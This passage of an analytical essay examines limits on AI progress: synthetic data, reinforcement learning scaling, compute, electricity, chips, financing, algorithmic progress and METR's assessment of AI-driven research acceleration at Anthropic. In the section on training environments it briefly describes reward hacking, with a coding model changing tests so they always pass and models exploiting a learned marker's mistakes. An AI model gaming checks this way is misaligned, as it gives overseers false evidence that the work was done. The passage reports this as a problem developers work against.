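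This is why synthetic data does best in fields with firm rules. Nature cites AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems from 100 million synthetic examples without human demonstrations. Developers can generate chess positions, mathematics and computer code in bulk and discard whatever is wrong, but they have no equivalent way to check an essay on the causes of the First World War.

The big labs keep their use of synthetic data largely private. OpenAI told Nature in 2024 that it used synthetic data along with public text, private data from partners and material from human trainers. Patel and Han consider it obvious that the labs now use synthetic data widely, but they did not test whether it can enlarge a training set without hurting the model. DeepSeek filters machine-generated text out of its web data, but this doesn't conflict with using synthetic data, since a lab can choose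 and check the text it generates itself. A lab can also train on the output of a stronger model. This practice, called distillation, matters mostly for how fast rivals catch up.

For ordinary prose, the main evidence for synthetic data is that labs use it and their models keep improving. That evidence is weak because many other things changed at the same time.

### What reinforcement learning needs in place of text

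Reinforcement learning gets around the text shortage because the model produces its own training material. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up for mathematics. At each step, the model attempts each of 48 problems 16 times, and a program scores every final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure then subtracts each problem's average score from the scores of its 16 attempts. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

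If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A developer therefore needs harder problems as the model improves.

Reinforcement learning uses a tiny amount of human-written material compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues trained repeatedly on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour).

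Few real tasks are as simple as a maths problem with one answer. For more complex tasks, a developer has to build a training environment. *RL Environments at Scale* (Brown, 2025) describes an environment as a reusable combination of tasks, an agent harness and rewards. In a coding environment, the task might be to fix a bug in a real program, the harness is the software that lets the model open files and run commands, and the reward depends on whether the repaired program passes its tests.

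These environments are expensive and hard to build well. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at frontier labs and at start-ups in the field for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*. The first environments covered mathematics and coding, and business work such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets is now a fast-growing category. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

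The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a coding model might change the tests so that they always pass. Preventing this takes repeated fixes to the tasks, and their quality falls as developers hire more people to write them. RL has replaced a shortage of text with a shortage of good tasks, which developers can partly ease by spending more.

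### How far RL scales

Pretraining has a scaling law that researchers have tested for years. RL has only recently acquired anything similar. Khatri and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute, C, increases:

pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C_mid brings the model to 91% of the possible gain and a hundred times brings it to 99%. In one run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the model's performance at 100,000.

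The ceiling applies to one model, one set of tasks and one training method, and all of these can change. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) ranks model size as the most important factor, because a larger model in the same experiments matched and then passed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

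*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss consistently performed better after reinforcement learning (RL), and that the relationship became clearer as RL compute increased. This makes RL less of a substitute for pretraining, because if pretraining stopped improving, RL would no longer benefit from better base models.

The best-known pessimistic estimate comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which uses OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models. A developer can improve such a model's answers by using more compute for RL during training or by letting the model reason for longer when someone uses it. Ord calculated that matching the gain from 100 times more reasoning takes about 10,000 times more RL compute.

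Labs could manage such increases at first because they started with so little RL compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. A lab in that position can increase RL compute 27-fold before it matches pretraining, and by then its total compute has only doubled. The next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. OpenAI had already increased RL compute more than tenfold between its models o1 and o3, and Ord concluded in 2025 that further jumps of this kind would soon be impractical.

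Epoch AI replied that this was too gloomy. It agreed that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already solve some of the time. But there is little public data on how RL scales, and developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3. RL can also teach a model to do things it could not do with any amount of reasoning time, so comparing how much of each is needed for the same gain misses part of RL's value.

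Evidence since then leans towards Epoch AI's view. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a 2026 update from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found rapid progress a year after Ord's warning. But this doesn't settle the argument, because pretraining also sped up in 2026 and public results don't show how much of the progress came from RL.

A Google DeepMind study suggests that tidy scaling laws may not exist for every kind of task. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing programs (not language models) in two video-game environments. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the programs' ratings by about 220 to 240 points on the Elo scale used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, a gap of this size means the stronger program beats the weaker one about 80% of the time.

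The trend held for runs with up to 100 times more compute than those the team had fitted it to. But in one of the games the best model size briefly shrank as compute grew, and the researchers argue that we should not expect scaling laws in arbitrary environments. A smooth curve for maths problems is therefore weak evidence of how RL will scale on tasks such as running a company.

### Where answers are hard to check

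RL needs a very large number of marked attempts. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 steps. At 768 attempts per step, a run of that length produces about 5.7 million attempts to mark. A program can check that many maths answers at almost no cost. If a human expert spent ten minutes on each, the marking would take about 950,000 hours, or roughly 500 years of full-time work.

Developers can use another model as the marker. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), a robotics study, describes the trade-off. A simple check of the final outcome takes little compute but gives the model little information about where it went wrong. A learned marker that scores the intermediate steps gives more detail but uses compute that could have gone into training. It also makes mistakes, which a model under training will learn to exploit.

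Some results also take too long to arrive. It may take several years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and by then many other things have affected the outcome.

METR's November 2026 tests found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker on tasks that need judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

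This limits RL as a replacement for text, although it is hard to say how firm the limit is. Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to others, since planning, finding errors and keeping track of a long argument are useful for almost any task. METR's results suggest that the carry-over was incomplete in late 2026, but they don't show that it has stopped, and low scores on hard new tests have often been temporary.

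### Longer reasoning at the time of use

A model can also give better answers without further training by working longer on each question. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. RL makes the extra length useful by rewarding reasoning that leads to right answers.

Models may differ in how much they gain from the extra room. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR hypothesis along these lines, which might explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss departed from its earlier trend in 2026 while broad measures of capability did not. METR published the hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its usual reports.

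The drawback of longer reasoning is that a developer pays for it every time someone asks a question, whereas it pays for training only once. An answer 100 times longer costs roughly 100 times as much to produce, which may be acceptable for a new drug or a mathematical proof but far too expensive for a customer-service chat. Epoch AI expects this expense to shrink, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly each year.

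## Could the growth of computing power stop?

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. This growth could end because the world can't make enough chips or electricity, or because companies decide that a bigger run isn't worth the money. A loss of investor funding seems the likelier cause of a slowdown before 2030, but it is much harder to forecast than a shortage of chips or electricity, since factories and power lines are fairly easy to count.

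### What the world could build by 2030

Most discussions of physical supply start from Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024. Epoch estimated how large a single training run could be in 2030 if supply grows roughly as the industry expects and one company gets 10% to 40% of it, with a separate ceiling for each possible obstacle.

| Obstacle | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
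|---|---|---|
| Electricity, one campus (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 20 to 600 times |
| Electricity, many sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 40 to 4,000 times |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 200 to 10,000 times |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 6,000 to 200,000 times |

The team expected electricity to run short first, followed by chips. They put the largest feasible training run at about 2 × 10^29 operations, which is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 400 times that of Grok 4. Their estimate of the limit set by data ranges from 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 operations, which is too wide to rule out much.

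If the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year from Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, it will reach the ceiling of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in early 2029, since a 400-fold increase takes 3.7 years at that rate (ln(400) ÷ ln(5)). If the ceiling is actually ten times higher or lower, that date moves by only 17 months.

### Electricity

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts including cooling and networking, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed 24-fold, to about 6 gigawatts. All US data centres combined used about 20 gigawatts in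 2024.

The team projected that US data centres would have 90 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, about 30 of them for AI. A company that held a third of the AI capacity and put 80% of its share into one run would have 8 gigawatts, only slightly more than it would need. The 80% may be too high, because a later analysis by Epoch AI found that AI power was split about equally among training, experiments and inference (running models for users). A company that could put only a third of its share into one run would have 3.3 gigawatts, and its largest run would be nearer 10^29 operations.

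The power supply for AI data centres is affordable, but getting it in place can take years. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 it would cost about 40% as much as the chips it feeds. A developer can build a gas or solar plant in under two years, but may wait up to two years for a transformer, about five for a grid connection and ten for a transmission line. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a company can finish the building long before the grid is ready. Some companies avoid the wait by buying power directly from a plant next door, as Amazon did with a nuclear station in Pennsylvania, although two utilities challenged its attempt to expand the deal. A company can also split a training run across several regions.

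So far these workarounds have been enough. The record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and stood at about 1.1 gigawatts in spring 2026. At that rate, a single site would reach 6 gigawatts in 2028. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) expects the largest runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts. It thinks the US is building enough to support runs of around 10 gigawatts, so energy probably won't stop the growth this decade.

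Construction still causes pauses. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest known AI data centre, with the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully bigger until the second half of 2027, after which several large projects, including Meta's Hyperion, should bring the record back to its trend of 3.3-fold growth a year. On that forecast the record would stall for more than a year, but the stall would be very weak evidence about the limits of AI.

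Colossus 2 is also far bigger than recent training runs require. Training Llama 3.1 used 4 × 10^25 operations over 72 days. At the same efficiency, 1.5 million H100s could do almost 4 × 10^27 in 72 days, more than seven times the Grok 4 run. Yet Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations. Several companies share Colossus 2, and it may never work as a single cluster, but the gap is large enough to suggest that developers in 2026 chose smaller runs than the hardware allowed.

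### Chips

An AI chip combines a processor, called a logic die, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Joining them requires a difficult step called advanced packaging. In 2024 Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to limit production. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had plenty of capacity for logic dies, since the two million H100s forecast for that year would use only about 5% of the relevant production line. According to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, its later data confirmed this expectation for 2025.

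A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would need the computing capacity of almost 20 million H100 chips. If no lab can get more than a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach the equivalent of about 100 million H100s before any lab could do the run. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million, roughly triple the total a year earlier. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, total sales would pass 100 million in the second half of 2027, well ahead of the 2030 date.

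This makes chips look less likely to limit scaling than they did in 2024, provided the factories keep expanding. A new chip plant takes three to five years to build, so supply in 2029 depends partly on decisions manufacturers are making now, based on how much they expect their customers to spend.

### How long a run can last

Developers can also get more compute by training for longer on the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. This can't go on indefinitely, because a developer who starts a very long run commits to chips and methods that will be out of date before the run ends.

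Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives more days of computing, while starting later gives better chips and methods. If the two together improve by a factor G each year, the best length for the run is:

length in years = 1 ÷ ln(G)

Epoch AI assumes that training methods improve by a factor of 3 each year and hardware by a factor of 1.35, for a combined factor of 4.05. This makes the best length for a training run 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14 months. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach this length in about May 2027, though they could do so as early as 2025 or as late as 2029.

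If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute per run would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. Epoch AI also notes that they can add new chips partway through a run, which weakens the case for delaying a run. The best run length also increases when progress slows. If methods stopped improving and only hardware got better, the same formula would put it at more than three years.

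The other limit on time is communication. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and updates its parameters, and chips in different places have to exchange results before the next step starts. Epoch AI considered a pessimistic case, with data centres spread around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round, and each update needs two trips, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens in each batch, the run could still process about 10^16 tokens, which is over 30 times the estimated stock of human-written text. Electricity supply would limit a developer long before communication time did.

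### What a dollar and a watt can buy

Chips improve even when budgets don't grow. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its 2016 P100 did, after inflation, but Epoch AI calculates that it does roughly 200 times as much work, making it about 37 times more cost-effective. Companies don't always buy the most cost-effective chips, so the amount of computing power the average dollar buys is a more useful measure. It has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

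Energy efficiency improves a little more slowly, at roughly 40% a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A company with a fixed power supply could therefore double its computing capacity about every two years by replacing its old chips.

These rates are impressive for any industry, but they are small next to the fivefold annual growth in computing power for frontier runs. At 49% a year, a lab with a flat budget would need four years to match one year of that growth. The rest has come mostly from higher spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that each year the performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold, their cost grew 1.9-fold and their power needs doubled.

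### What the runs cost

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of compute for a current frontier training run at about $500 million, and for the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. If compute per run keeps growing fivefold a year and a dollar buys 35% to 49% more compute each year, the cost of a run rises about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a frontier run would grow from $500 million in early 2026 to roughly $6 billion in 2028 and $65 billion to $95 billion in 2030.

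Labs can manage the rising cost of training runs in the near term. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a $500 million run would be about 1% of that. Most of a lab's compute goes to research and serving customers, so a lab willing to run fewer experiments could make its largest run ten times bigger without raising its overall budget by much. By 2030, cutting experiments would no longer free up enough money, because a single run would cost more than OpenAI's entire planned compute spending for 2026.

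The labs' total budgets have been growing almost as fast. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

Part of this growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't continue indefinitely. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Quadrupling every year would then require AI capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Josh You thinks this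 would be feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### Who is paying

Much of the money comes from five companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI found that their combined capital spending was growing about 70% a year and the cash from their operations about 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon was already close. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion in the year to March 2025 to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026.

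Running out of spare cash doesn't force a company to stop. All five are profitable and can borrow or sell shares, but lenders and shareholders could refuse.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance the growth of computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for data centres and chips that Anthropic will use, under a plan the company announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Most of this debt is backed by Google or by the chip designer Broadcom, which promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion of the Broadcom-backed debt. Those who lent $4.5 billion without the guarantee, and who would be repaid after the others, required 8.5%. Investors will therefore take a risk on a frontier lab directly, but at a higher interest rate, and most of the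 money they lent was backed by a richer company.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but The Information calls capital the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that one gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. These views can largely be reconciled, since the Anthropic deals show that tens of billions are available, while the projections for 2030 run to trillions. Analysts expect spending growth to slow sharply. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays roughly flat until 2030.

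### How disappointing revenue could cause the slowdown

Bengio and colleagues warn that investment depends on revenue that may not arrive. Many businesses are struggling to adopt AI, and consumer trust is low on average. If the investments don't earn enough, companies may cut spending sharply, which would slow the fivefold growth in training compute. Models would then improve more slowly, because gains would have to come mainly from better methods.

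Growth in computing power could stop even if scaling still worked. If investors feared a plateau and stopped paying for compute, models would improve less, which would seem to confirm the fear. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a technical limit.

Better models don't guarantee more revenue, either. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted. Bengio and colleagues cite GPT-4.5 as a case where extra scale may not have brought a proportionate economic return.

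Timing makes the risk worse. Labs often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains. They lose money on idle chips if they buy too much and lose customers to rivals if they buy too little. A company also pays for a data centre at once but deducts the cost from its profits over several years, so profits can look healthy well after the spending has become a mistake.

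In 2026 computing power was in short supply. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, and the company struggled to serve its paying customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grew 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough, based on proxies such as Google's traffic, but rental prices for AI chips also rose by about 30% that year, which points to a shortage too.

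Strong demand makes a collapse in investment less likely soon, but one is still possible because AI revenue is small compared with the investment. Anthropic's revenue of $47 billion and the $25 billion that OpenAI had passed by February come to about a tenth of the $730 billion that analysts expected the big cloud companies to invest in 2026. Those companies also earn money from AI in other ways, and the equipment lasts for several years, but the buildout still depends on future revenue. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth can continue through the decade, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons it might not.

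### If spending stopped growing

If every lab froze its budget, effective compute would still grow almost fourfold a year at the growth rates Gundlach and colleagues use. That figure depends heavily on which of the rates above one assumes. The table multiplies the yearly gain in compute per dollar by the yearly gain from better methods. Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from methods is threefold a year, with a range of two- to sixfold.

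| Case | Compute | Methods | Effective compute per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 5× | 3× | 15× | 10 months |
| Flat budget, hardware gains since 2023 | 1.49× | 3× | 4.5× | 18 months |
| Flat budget, older hardware trend | 1.35× | 3× | 4.1× | 20 months |
| Flat budget, low end of both ranges | 1.25× | 2× | 2.5× | 30 months |
| Flat budget, methods stop improving | 1.49× | 1× | 1.49× | almost 6 years |

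In the central cases, a tenfold gain would take about twice as long as it does now, which would be a marked slowdown but far from a halt. Only the last row looks like a plateau, and that would require methods and funding to stall at the same time.

The flat-budget rows somewhat understate growth in the first few years, because companies keep the chips they already own. If spending follows Vanguard's forecast, a constant share goes on chips, nobody retires any, and each dollar buys 49% more compute every year, the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.8-fold in 2026, 2.4-fold in 2027, 1.9-fold in 2028 and 1.7-fold in 2029, with annual growth gradually falling towards 1.49-fold. With threefold yearly gains from better methods, effective compute would still be growing about fivefold a year in 2029.

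Other assumptions could make the table too optimistic. The hardware rate measures the price of buying chips, but labs mostly rent them, and rents were rising in 2026. That rate also depends on Nvidia and its competitors continuing to design better chips for customers who have stopped increasing their orders. The methods column is the most uncertain, because it treats better methods as if they arrived on their own, when researchers find them by running experiments that use compute.

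## Could algorithmic progress run out?

Better methods need no new training text, and they can raise capability on the chips a lab already owns. Researchers measure their effect by tracking how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. If one model needed 10^25 operations to reach a certain score, and another reached the same score a year later with 2 × 10^24, methods improved fivefold in that year.

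For some time, the usual estimate of algorithmic progress was threefold a year. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published this estimate in 2024, using models from 2012 to 2023 and looking mainly at pretraining. Their estimate leaves out most of what labs have gained from reinforcement learning.

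*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind, covers RL too, because it uses a general capability score built in the same way as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take a family of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same methods and data. Only compute differs, so the scores show what extra compute is worth by itself. The team had enough data for three families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 points, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.
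2. Subtract this compute effect from the scores of frontier models. The remainder rose by about 0.30 points a year, and the team credits this to better methods and data.
3. Convert the 0.30 points back into compute. This comes to a sixfold saving each year.

Fivefold annual growth in compute should add 0.27 points a year. Adding the 0.30 from better methods gives 0.57, close to the 0.55 points a year by which the frontier actually rose. On these figures, better methods supplied about half of the progress.

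The sixfold figure is still very uncertain, because it depends on which Llama family sets the value of compute. The original Llama gives fivefold, Llama 2 gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The team is suspicious of the last number but found no reason to exclude it. The method also assumes that an improvement is worth the same at every scale, which is probably false. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It replaced an older design in 2017 and 2018, and its advantage grew as developers scaled up.

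| Estimate | Models it follows | Yearly saving in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | mainly pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | the most capable models | 6× (range 1× to 50×) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | models with the best methods for their compute | 9× (range 3× to 40×) |
| MIRI | the cheapest model so far at each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× |

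The bottom row measures something different from the others. A reader of the same post on the forum LessWrong objected that the result depends on models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute. Almost any later model of similar capability then looks like a breakthrough. The figure may indicate how little compute a follower needs to match an inefficiently trained model, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best methods improve.

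### Better text or better model design?

All of these estimates combine the gains from better text and better model design. Patel and Han tried to separate these gains in their small-model experiment, where they attributed a 12-fold saving to better text and a 3.7-fold saving to better recipes, meaning model design and training settings. For the years from 2019 to 2025, they took a model recipe that was public at the time and a public text collection, then trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations.

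The model recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The training text starts with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. By 2025 it includes collections such as UltraFineWeb, which filters scrapes of the whole web with far more sophisticated methods.

Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because they could not compare loss across different training texts. They repeated the training from different random starting points to reduce the noise. The 12-fold and 3.7-fold savings are the results at 10^19 operations. The two kinds of gain hardly depended on each other, and simply adding their effects accounts for 88% of the variation in scores.

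Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is much slower than any rate in the table above. Some gap is unsurprising because the experiment left out RL and everything labs keep secret, but the result suggests that public pretraining research alone progresses at a modest pace.

A run of 10^26 operations is also ten million times bigger than the experiment, and Patel and Han give two reasons to expect a different result at that size.

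Much of the work on model design has aimed at making larger amounts of compute usable. As models and clusters grow, memory runs out, training becomes impractically slow, and the updates to a model's parameters can grow uncontrollably or shrink to almost nothing. Researchers responded with more stable designs and with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These problems barely arise in a training run of 10^19 operations, so experiments at that scale show little of the solutions' benefit.

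The other reason is that, as Mohri and colleagues also found, heavy text filtering helps small models but can hold back large ones, and overtraining makes this worse. For both reasons, the 12 to 3.7 split probably exaggerates the role of text at the frontier.

If text did matter that much, progress would have a limit, since a developer can filter a fixed collection only so far. But the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, points out that this work suits automation. An AI system can train small models on different text, see which text works best and try again. So automated research might speed up data work considerably before reaching any limit.

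### How much methods matter at the frontier

In the December 2026 article that published Anthropic's loss curve, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

Kaplan also says that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. The measurements above rely on public estimates. If the estimates were too high by the same factor every year, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress would not change. If the error has been growing, methods have improved faster than the published figures suggest.

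"Dominated" is a stronger word than those figures support. With compute growing fivefold a year, a threefold gain from methods accounts for about 40% of the growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale), and a sixfold gain for just over half. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% to 80% for the share from methods, which is closer to Kaplan's description. Kaplan has better information than outsiders, who have no way to check it.

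Compute is still important, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The final training run takes only a small share of a lab's compute, so a lab can keep its largest runs small while using far more compute to find better methods.

### How ideas and compute could fail together

Algorithmic progress could run out because researchers find the easiest ideas first, and some of those gains can't be repeated. For example, the Chinchilla correction of 2022 fixed a mistake in how labs balanced model size against the amount of training text, which can only be fixed once. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, adds that every later experiment has to draw on the same limited computing power.

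A simple model of Greenblatt's, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, puts numbers on this:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If compute stays the same, doubling the labour speeds up progress by only 46%, and ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the speed. Progress depends on both researchers and chips, because researchers come up with the ideas worth testing and need chips to find out which ones work.

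This gets worse if ideas become harder to find, because the same effort then produces less progress each year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that past progress stayed steady because labs hired people and bought chips at an exponential rate. A steady gain from methods, whether threefold or sixfold, is therefore no evidence that ideas are plentiful, since it might only reflect exponential growth in resources.

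This link between compute and ideas undermines the flat-budget forecasts, which assume that methods keep improving threefold a year after spending stops growing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* instead assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute investment, so a compute slowdown also slows improvement in methods.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. With a flat budget and cheaper chips, compute grows 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold, a quarter of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. If progress in methods also slows to a quarter of its old pace, from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, effective compute grows slightly less than twofold a year. A tenfold gain in effective compute would then take almost three and a half years, compared with 18 months if methods kept improving at the old pace and 10 months on the recent trend.

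A real slowdown would probably be gentler than this case. A lab would keep the chips it already has and could move some from training to experiments. It could also use AI systems to do more of the research, although those systems need chips too.

### What METR found at Anthropic

If ideas were running out, a leading lab should be among the first to notice. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees between August and October 2026 and studied the company's internal benchmark scores, compute and headcount.

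Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On their main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it, and other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

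Epoch AI dates the earlier near-doubling in the pace of frontier progress to April 2024, right at the start of the comparison period, so the period was not slow for the field as a whole. It may have been slow for Anthropic, though. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a relatively weak stretch for the company before late 2025 could make the later rise look bigger than it was. Todd had already suggested, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Anthropic was lagging on the index and might just have caught up.

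METR's own data give this some support, because the speed-up shrinks to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Unreleased models are evidence against a single jump in progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including Anthropic's internal models makes that conclusion much harder to support and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

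METR is confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but staff saw early signs of such contributions.

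### The evidence nobody outside can see

According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but the public cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which would show whether ideas are getting scarcer.

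There are some reasons to trust METR. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down.

Anthropic seems to have understated its progress, even though it was about to sell shares and might have wanted to exaggerate. In August it told the public that AI was making its research faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report put its central estimate just below two, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR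 judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this at under 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

### Was it AI or more computing power?

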